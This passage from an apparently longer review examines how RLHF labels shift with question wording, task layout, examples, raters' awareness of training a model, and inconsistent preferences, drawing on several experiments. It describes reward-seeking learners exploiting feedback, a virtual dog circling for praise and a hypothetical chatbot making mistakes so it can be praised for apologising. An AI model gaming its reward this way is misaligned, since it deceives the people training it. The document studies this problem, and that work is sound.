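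Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. They gave another group the factual questions with some context, such as whether the dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The gap remained, and for meals and pets the context did not significantly change the factual answers. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, did not significantly change the results, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgement has consequences. Someone who wrongly calls a dog large has made a factual mistake, but someone who wrongly rules that it breaks the code may also have harmed its owner. A rater who thinks this way will want more evidence before finding a violation.

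The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using people's rule judgements as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels wrongly flagged more items as violations.

Suppose that 58 out of 100 people call a medium-sized dog large, but only 42 say it breaks the pet code. A model trained on the factual labels will estimate a 58 per cent chance of a violation for similar dogs, so software that rejects anything above 50 per cent will reject them. If the model is trained on the rule judgements instead, it will estimate 42 per cent and the software will accept them. A Great Dane or a chihuahua would probably get the same result with either model, so the harsher treatment falls on borderline cases.

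The loss of accuracy was large. On average it matched the effect of corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or of throwing away 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For comments, replacing the factual labels with rule judgements improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels improved it by 2.1 per cent. (The comment models' results varied a good deal, and the gap was not significant in every test.)

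These figures are based on treating the rule judgements as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people *should* settle the facts first and then apply the rule, and a developer who wanted strict enforcement might prefer the harsher model. But the developer cannot assume that factual labels will match the decisions people would make about the rule.

The experiment is more like the task in which DeepMind's raters reported whether Sparrow had broken a rule than like choosing between two chatbot answers. Still, a developer could easily make the same substitution with medical advice, asking raters the factual question "Does answer A leave out a possible drug interaction?" instead of asking them to judge "Does answer A break our rule against unsafe advice?" If raters behave as they did with dogs and school meals, a model trained on the factual answers would be stricter than the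 raters.

### The same definitions on a different screen

The layout of a task can change the answers even when the definitions stay the same. Survey researchers divide answering into four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming an answer and fitting it to the available options. Eckman and colleagues point out that respondents can move back and forth between these steps, so reading the options may change how someone understands the question.

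People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more open to such effects than questions about facts. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites this example and tests whether something similar happens with training data. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts of the same labelling task, all with the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each layout.

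| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

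Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. This fits survey research on "tick all that apply" questions, where people often choose one or two reasonable options and stop reading. Separate yes/no questions make people consider each option but also encourage them to say "yes" out of habit, so the higher counts are not necessarily more accurate. Fatigue may also matter, since raters who went through their tweets twice applied whichever label came second less often than raters who began with it.

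The researchers trained a separate set of models on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a language model then common for classifying text. They compared the models' predictions on new tweets with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For offensive language, agreement between models from different layouts ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, and the model from the single-screen layout differed most from the others. For hate speech, the range was 0.75 to 0.84.

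It is harder to say how much of this difference the layout caused, because two models trained on different people's labels would differ somewhat even if everybody had used the same screen. Models also did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, as they might have if each had learned the peculiarities of its layout. Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged only from 0.77 to 0.80 when the models were tested on labels from all five layouts together. The experiment therefore shows that layout changed the labels and that models trained on them made different predictions, but the effect on overall accuracy was modest. Like the other studies of hate speech, it dealt with single posts.

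### Examples that define the task

Instructions usually contain examples, which raters may imitate more closely than the developers intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, about 73 per cent of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same simple word pattern, as did about 61 per cent of the workers' questions. In one dataset about the duration of events, every example in the instructions contained "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the workers' questions.

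To check whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without samples. "How long" appeared in 68 per cent of the questions when the instructions had samples and 38 per cent when they had none. For another dataset, Quoref, the pattern "what is the name" fell from 32 to 8 per cent without samples. Only ten students took part, but the samples seem to have had a large effect on both tasks.

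The pattern also affected trained models. Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a language model, only on the Quoref questions that fitted the pattern. It scored 85.9 out of 100 on new questions that fitted the pattern and 66.0 on the rest. A larger version scored 92.1 and 81.1. When the researchers trained the smaller version on all the questions, it scored 86.7 and 73.1, a narrower gap. Questions about names may be easier, which would account for some of the difference, but the improvement on the other questions shows that a lack of variety in training was part of the problem.

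These workers wrote questions, so the closest parallel in RLHF is the sample answers that contractors write before anyone compares outputs. Something similar could happen when raters judge answers. Eckman and colleagues report that when a survey question gives only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common items. If the instructions illustrate dangerous medical advice only with overdoses, raters may not think of drug interactions when they read answer A.

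### Experiments closer to chatbot training

Researchers have studied labelling instructions much less than survey questions. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on whether instructions with clearer wording and a lower reading level would improve labels. There is also little direct evidence on how different instructions affect people who compare chatbot answers.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) comes close to testing the effect of wording, but it changed the form of the judgement and kept the criteria the same. Raters either scored single chatbot answers from 1 to 7 or compared two answers and chose one or "equal". In both versions, the researchers told them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgement. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4.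 These implied preferences differed from the direct comparisons for 58 per cent of 500 pairs. In some cases, raters gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

The 58 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. Two answers that both scored 6 counted as a disagreement if a rater then preferred one of them. Ordinary disagreement between raters also contributes. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7 per cent of the time, even counting a half match when just one side said "equal".

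Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models, some on comparisons and some on scores. They had too few human judgements, so they used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers from a small language model. When people compared the answers directly, picking with the comparison-trained reward model improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and picking with the score-trained one improved on it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points. So the form of the judgement affected which training method appeared to work better.

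*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which rewording the question changed people's comparisons and what an algorithm learned from them, though people were comparing paths through a task rather than pieces of text.

Other recent work studies language models as raters, which developers use for AI feedback. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), researchers rewrote a labelling prompt without changing its meaning. Rearranging the clauses shifted the model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the instructions fixed and changed only the range of the scores. Models matched people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

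More detailed instructions don't always help an AI rater. *CQA-Eval* (2025) covers judgements of long answers to medical questions, a task much like judging the ibuprofen answers. Fine-grained instructions could bring GPT-4o's judgements of correctness closer to experts', but coarser instructions worked better for relevance.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label Kern's 3,000 tweets using 12 versions of the task with the same definitions. The versions differed in whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language together, received tweets one at a time or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. When a model repeated the same version, it gave nearly the same labels (median kappa 0.91), but agreement fell to 0.76 between versions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53 per cent across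 models and versions.

Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points but raised the share that models called offensive by nearly 3 points. A developer who tests instructions on people therefore cannot assume that an AI rater will respond the same way. Reiter and colleagues did not train a model on these labels and say they don't know whether the differences would carry over to one.

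### Do wording effects average out?

Developers collect many thousands of judgements, but this cancels out the effects of odd wording only if those effects vary at random from rater to rater. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the variation in labels that comes from the items, the raters and the circumstances of the task. Adding raters averages out the differences between them, but not the effects of circumstances they all share, such as the question they are asked.

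Suppose the developers want to know which ibuprofen answer would help the user make a safe decision. If they asked raters that, 40 per cent would choose answer A. Instead they ask which answer is more helpful, and 70 per cent choose A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then scores 0.85 above B, when the intended question would have put it 0.41 below. Increasing the number of raters from 100 to 10,000 would cut the margin of error on the 70 per cent from about 9 points either way to less than 1, which would make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking without correcting it.

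Random mistakes do less damage. If one rater in five ignores the question and clicks at random, A's share falls from 70 to 66 per cent and its lead from 0.85 to 0.66, but random clicking cannot put B ahead.

When raters compare two answers, strict wording that lowers their opinion of both equally doesn't change the score gap. A general tendency to find more violations might therefore disappear in comparisons, so the results on tweets and dogs may not apply directly to chatbot training. But wording does change the gap when it affects one answer more than the other. For example, "helpful" favours A's reassurance, while "safe" favours B's warning. The shift was also uneven in the experiment on facts and rules, where contentious items were generally more likely to receive different labels.

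When AI raters label 3,000 tweets, the usual margin of error for the share of offensive posts is plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between task versions and models, the margin grew to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets would reduce the sampling error but leave nearly all of the added variation. In Kern's experiment with human raters, the share of each label also varied across the five layouts far more than sampling error would explain.

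They recommend running at least two reasonable versions of a task on the same items, which would at least reveal a shift that can't be seen with a single version. Developers could do the same with human raters by giving half of them different wording, but they would still have to decide which question they meant to ask. If 70 per cent choose A as more helpful and 40 per cent choose it as safer, the average is 55 per cent, which measures neither helpfulness nor safety.

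## Do people judge differently when they know they are teaching a machine?

A rater who knows that a choice will train a model may choose based on what the model will learn rather than which answer is better. For example, someone who finds both ibuprofen answers equally good, but has seen the model give breezy replies all week, might choose B to make its replies less breezy. Researchers have studied this kind of teaching with bargaining games, virtual dogs and a card-playing robot, where they could control what people believed about the learner.

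### Giving up money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. Both get their shares if the second player accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer at their own expense.

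In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers each, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and $3 or less counted as unfair. The researchers told about half the players that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. These players also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group heard nothing about training.

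Players who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the other players did, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Rejecting an offer cost very little, because each player received only 5 per cent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average.

These players had a selfish reason to teach fairness, because the AI would later make offers to them, with a larger bonus at stake. A second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would make offers only to others. That group rejected unfair offers about as often as players who expected to receive the AI's offers themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

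The table shows the size of each gap, calculated from the paper's test statistics. The standard deviation measures how much individual players differ from one another. The last column converts standard deviations to percentage points using a figure from *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-scanning study that involved no AI training. Its 63 players rejected 44 per cent of offers that gave them less than the proposer, with a standard deviation of 33 points. The two studies used different offers, so the percentage points are only a rough guide.

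| What the researchers told players | Extra rejections of unfair offers, in standard deviations | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: you will meet the AI you train | 0.36 | 12 points |
| Experiment 2: you will meet the AI you train | 0.62 | 21 points |
| Experiment 2: only other people will meet it | 0.69 | 23 points |

In both experiments, players showed no detectable difference in how they responded to offers from the AI and from people, although most earlier studies had found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a machine. So the players' behaviour changed here because they had the chance to teach.

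*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Players might have behaved better because they felt watched, so the researchers removed the webcam icon. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that players who were training the AI still gave up money. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the players still knew that somebody would use their choices.

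The change also lasted. When players came back two or three days later, the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, although the first session took only about five minutes. Players may instead have decided which offers were insulting and seen no reason to change their minds.

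The researchers did not ask players about their motives. Kool told the university that the experiment might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

What the AI would learn from these choices depends on how it uses them. In an invented example, people splitting $10 ordinarily accept 70 per cent of $3 offers and 80 per cent of $4 offers. An AI trained to keep as much money as possible would offer $3, because that would earn it an average of 0.7 × $7 = $4.90, compared with 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 for offering $4. If players accepted only 55 per cent of $3 offers while training the AI, offering $3 would earn it an average of 0.55 × $7 = $3.85, so it would offer $4 instead. The players would have made the AI fairer by exaggerating their dislike of $3 offers. But a developer who used the same data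 to predict how people normally respond to $3 offers would underestimate their acceptance rate by 15 percentage points.

Treiman gave a similar example from driving. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. In St Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned from perfect driving might be more dangerous than one that drove like everybody else.

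People can also misuse the chance to teach a machine. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and sexist remarks, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

### Do people plan the lesson?

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether people work out what to teach an AI or simply react. This time the AI was learning to *respond* to offers, which the players or other participants would make in a later session. A selfish player should now accept unfair offers. Accepting $2 out of $10 earns $2 immediately and teaches the AI to accept $2, so the player can make the same offer later and keep $8. Rejecting the $2 gives up that money and teaches the AI to reject the same offer later.

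Across three experiments, players rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that the players relied more on intuition than on calculation. Earlier research supports a link between intuition and rejecting offers. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 306 people responded to 20 offers and took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting but wrong answer. People who did better on the test accepted more offers.

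A player could think carefully, decide that an AI shouldn't put up with unfair treatment, and pay to teach it that, so the 2025 result is better evidence against self-interest than against deliberation. If intuition explains the result, raters may not notice that knowing about the training has changed their choices, so asking them about it would not help much.

### Rewards as payment and rewards as messages

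Treiman's players didn't know how the AI would learn from their choices, so they had to guess. Experiments on animal training give some idea of what people expect from a learner.

When parents give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet, the child might learn that the toilet is a good way to get sweets, in which case the sweets work as *reinforcement*. Or the child might reason that using the toilet must be right because it pleased the parents, in which case the sweets work as *communication*. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) sets out this distinction and tests which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

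Their method grew out of a task in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015). Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a house along a path and stay out of a garden. After each step the dog took, they responded with a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded these responses from −1 to +1.

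An obvious way to teach the dog is to praise it for moving along the path towards the house, scold it for entering the garden, and praise it for coming out again. But a dog that maximises its rewards can exploit this by collecting praise along the path, accepting two scoldings to cut back through the garden, and starting again.

Whether the loop pays depends on how much the dog values later rewards. A reward-maximising learner adds up the feedback it can expect from an action:

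f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the immediate feedback, f₁ the feedback one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Suppose that praise is worth 0.5 and scolding −0.5, and that the dog is one step from the house. Going in earns 0.5 and ends the walk. Turning back brings two scoldings and four praises, and returns the dog to the same spot. If γ is 0.9, circling for ever is worth

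0.5 × (−1 − 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) / (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.95

The dog never goes in. If γ is 0.8, circling is worth only 0.06, and the dog enters the house.

A dog that treats feedback as communication avoids this problem because it uses each response as evidence of what the trainer wants. If the trainer's responses fit the intended behaviour nine times in ten, each scolding in the garden favours "keep to the path" over "circle through the garden" by 9 to 1, and two scoldings favour it by 81 to 1.

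In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single steps by 24 different dogs. All but three gave more reward than punishment over the loop, and the average total was +1.20. Most also thought that dogs take the future into account, since 92 per cent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. So by their own account of what dogs like, most of them were rewarding the dog for walking in circles.

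They also taught in different ways. Seventeen people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a reward-maximising dog could have kept earning praise by pacing back and forth. Most of this group had mentioned going to the house when describing the task beforehand, so they understood the goal. Only one of the 39 gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

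Most people still rewarded the loop when they watched one dog for longer. In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days", and the researchers promised a bonus that depended on how well it learned. The dog followed a script in which it improved, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. This time the average total for the loop fell to +0.67, but 24 people still gave it a positive total, and so would have rewarded a reward-maximising dog for circling. People had also reduced their praise for correct steps as the dog improved, as if weaning it off rewards.

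A scripted dog cannot react to its trainer, but in 2019 Ho and colleagues added experiments in which people taught learning algorithms, some of which treated feedback as reinforcement and others as communication. People again strongly tended to use feedback as communication. They could have stopped a reward-maximising learner from looping by rewarding it only for reaching the house, or by punishing it enough for going back to cancel out the praise.

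### The same step, praised or punished

Trainers praised the dog less as it improved, which suggests that feedback depends on how well the learner is already doing. But they might also have praised it less because they were tired. To separate the two explanations, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed every trainer the same step, taken by dogs with different histories (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017).

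Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and in the first two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The table shows the feedback participants gave for the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to +50.

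| Earlier behaviour | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: avoided them by a longer route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and criticise it otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant.

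MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback of this kind resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is the value of taking it minus the value of what the learner currently does. Suppose the green route is worth 0, the longer route 5 and the best route 10. The longer route then has an advantage of +5 for a bad dog that currently takes the green route, −5 for a good dog that takes the best route, and 0 for a dog that already takes the longer route. People gave that last dog negative feedback, perhaps to get it to improve, so the formula fits their behaviour only loosely.

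When trainers praise an action less and less as the learner masters it, an algorithm that ignores the learner's progress can go wrong. TAMER, an earlier method, treats feedback as a fixed measure of how good an action is, so it can register fading praise as a lower rating and unlearn the behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, which instead treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours.

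The experiment doesn't prove that people were teaching deliberately, because a mediocre route may simply look better after two bad ones. Either way, the score recorded for one step in the training data depends on what the person saw earlier. If the algorithm doesn't receive that history as input, the history becomes part of the hidden context.

### One goal and many marking schemes

Teachers with the same goal can also disagree about how to score a failed attempt. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to help a robot learn the card game Set (*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, 2025). The robot had to find three cards that were either all alike or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and shading). Every board of 12 cards had one solution, which the participants could see. They scored each of the robot's attempts from 1 to 10,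 and the researchers didn't tell them how to choose the score.

Nearly everybody gave correct answers full marks, but people scored wrong answers differently. The robot might pick two of the three right cards, yet its trio might meet the rule on only one feature. Someone who counted right cards would give this a fairly high score, while someone who counted features would give it a low one. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores using these two counts. Nine people gave significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. The formulas explained 84 per cent of the variation in scores on average, so people applied their own schemes fairly consistently.

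The researchers then used each person's formula to score millions of simplified boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the solution 62.9 per cent of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3.2 to 100 per cent. Random guessing would succeed about 2 per cent of the time, since each board had eight cards and therefore 56 possible trios. People who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not produce significantly better networks, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

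The networks learned from tidy formulas instead of the original scores, and another kind of algorithm might have performed better with the weaker schemes. The participants knew what the robot should ultimately do, but they had no rule for comparing one wrong answer with another. Raters often face the same problem when both of a chatbot's answers have faults.

### Reporting a preference or correcting a learner

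Raters can use a label to report what they prefer or to try to change what a learner does next. The bargaining and dog-training experiments suggest that people readily try to change a learner's behavior when they have a learner in mind, but RLHF normally treats every choice as a report of preference.

A rater might think answers A and B are equally good and want users to see each half the time, but notice that the model gives A nine times in ten. The rater would split their votes evenly if they were only reporting a preference, but might choose B nine times in ten to correct the model. The table shows how often the model would give A after training in each case, using the formula for RLHF's exact solution and assuming that A and B are the only possible answers.

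| Rater's votes for A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reporting) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% (correcting) | 50% | 10% | Almost never |

The even split changes nothing, because equal scores leave the model as it was. Correcting the model produces exactly the balance the rater wants if β is 1, but overshoots if the penalty for change is smaller. Raters don't know β, so they can't tell how hard to push. The developers, meanwhile, see a score gap of 2.2 in favour of B and may conclude that the rater thinks it much better. (Choice models differ in how they interpret such votes.)

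### How far does this apply to paid raters?

Some of these effects matter less when raters compare two finished texts. Extra generosity towards a model that used to be worse and strict wording both cancel out, because they affect both answers. The dog's loop is also unlikely to appear. Ho and colleagues point out that reinforcement and communication make identical predictions when the learner only has to choose one of several actions, and choosing an answer to a single request is much like that.

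The loop could return if developers rewarded a model for every turn of a conversation. A rater might praise the model each time it apologised gracefully for a mistake. A model trained to collect the most praise over a whole conversation could then earn praise by making mistakes and apologising for them.

Raters who want to correct a model may favour the answer that offsets its current habits. Suppose an early model is cold, and 70 per cent of raters choose the friendly answer A to make it warmer. After training it becomes glib, and 70 per cent choose B to counter that. If the developers pool equal numbers of votes from both periods, the score gap between A and B is zero, just as it would be if raters were indifferent. This is most likely when the same raters judge several versions of a model and notice its habits.

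Instructions can make raters more or less likely to teach the model. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters which output they would rather receive. This invited them to report a preference, and a candidate who chose ratings to correct the model could have failed OpenAI's screening test. Anthropic's workers had more opportunity to teach because they saw how the model tended to respond over several turns and had few definitions to follow.

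Another difference is that Treiman's players had to give up money to teach the AI, whereas a rater can usually choose either answer for the same pay. That should make teaching easier, unless the rater fears losing work for disagreeing with the developers. But a rater who supplies a few of many thousands of comparisons may feel that trying to teach the model is pointless.

Most raters also don't see the model change as they work. Georgiou and colleagues come closest to this situation, because they told participants that the robot would learn from their scores only after the session. People still used different marking schemes. But the study had no group who thought their scores would not train the robot, so it can't show whether expecting to teach the robot affected how people marked.

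Raters who know they are teaching a model may all push it in the same direction, so agreement rates won't reveal the effect. Researchers could look for it by giving separate groups the same pairs of answers and telling only some groups that their choices would train an assistant for other people. They could also show some raters a run of reckless answers first, and others a run of overcautious ones, to test whether raters correct for the model's recent behaviour. If raters are only reporting their preferences, the groups should choose the same answers. However, a difference after the reckless answers could also arise because raters judge later answers by contrast with the earlier ones.

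## Do raters hold the preferences that training assumes?

Whether raters click to report a preference or to correct the model, developers treat the click as evidence of a view the rater already held. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters held such a view before deciding how to combine their votes. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one while answering.

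### Missing opinions and improvised ones

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who thinks neither of the two ibuprofen answers is better may still click A because the screen requires a choice.

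A rater with a *constructed preference* does care about the matter but forms a judgement on the spot, from whatever comes to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. In a classic 1971 study by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. If they had held a fixed ranking, they would have favoured the same gamble both times. Similarly, a rater might choose answer A on most days but choose B after reading a news story about painkillers.

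Ghafouri and colleagues accept that constructed preferences can be useful. Someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for it, and they think training on that preference is defensible. A person who clicks at random has no preference to learn, but the two are hard to tell apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Leaving ties aside, two very different groups could produce that figure. In one, 36 per cent of raters have a settled preference and the rest toss a coin:

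0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

In the other, everybody leans towards one answer and follows that leaning 80 per cent of the time:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A third round would not distinguish the two groups, since 52 per cent of raters in each would give the same answer all three times. A difference would appear only in the fourth round, and it would be small (44 per cent against 41).

### Settled preferences about different things

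Raters with firm preferences can still mislead developers if they mean different things by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one rater might take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If these raters judge the ibuprofen answers again a month later, each could make the same choice as before, and all three would pass the consistency check despite using different standards.

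Psychologists say such a question lacks *measurement invariance*, meaning that it doesn't measure the same thing in everyone who answers it. Researchers can look for different readings by interviewing raters about how they decided. They can also use differential item functioning, a statistical method that looks for questions answered differently by groups of people who score alike overall, but this requires some idea of which groups to compare. A simpler check for RLHF would be to ask raters which answer is more informative and which is more reassuring, then see which judgment predicts each rater's "helpful" clicks.

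If raters disagree because their values differ, a developer might train the model to adapt to different users, but if they disagree because they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models and score each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number, and the researchers gave no guidelines on what counted as a good answer. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score 150 chatbot requests from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful), according to their own values. These participants didn't see any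 answers to the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find similar prompts. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, which lets a computer estimate how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | What people scored | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
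| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
| PluriHarms | Requests to a chatbot | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

Both percentages probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the chatbot's answers were identical in only 65. In the rest, the person may have thought one answer was better.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request to be more harmful. In one of these pairs, both requests were for stories about children tormenting a cat, but the second involved more graphic injuries. The researchers' breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who gave the worse request the higher score, as they should have. Under a stricter count, 78 results (11.6 per cent) were strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, scores differed by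 more than 30 points on requests with the same meaning. In the other 31, the milder request scored more than 15 points higher.

The three pairs with the same meaning are the most informative.

| Subject of the two requests | People whose scores differed by over 30 | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
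| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

People contradicted themselves about equally often on the app and the reactor. For the app, the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so an average over many raters would be reliable. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding raters would not remove that shift. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and that decision is debatable for the reactor because the second request mentioned maximising power output, which some people may have taken as a more innocent aim.

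### The 44 repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which a person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by an average of 35 points. They sorted these cases using their own judgment of the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

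| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (confusion or careless reading) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a remark about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

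The 44 cases include only people who were inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among raters in general. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers had already reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, then took it as support for their categories when all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar courtesies ended up as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. Only four cases involved contested values, where the researchers argue that these problems matter most, and none of them was a non-attitude.

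PRISM's design allows other explanations. Participants scored up to four answers together, so the same greeting might earn 100 beside weak answers and 10 beside better ones. In later turns they scored two answers from a single model, which can occasionally produce the same text twice. Some "repeated" ratings may therefore come from one screen, and a gap between those would suggest carelessness with the slider more than a change of mind. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale is demanding to use and adds some noise to each person's scores.

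PRISM also includes a broader test of whether people's preferences are consistent. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them in a chatbot. Afterwards, they rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities, and how much each quality had influenced their choice. Their earlier ratings of importance were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choice. This is consistent with people constructing their preferences during the conversation, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the topics, the models or the task design could also explain it.

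### What happens without the inconsistent raters?

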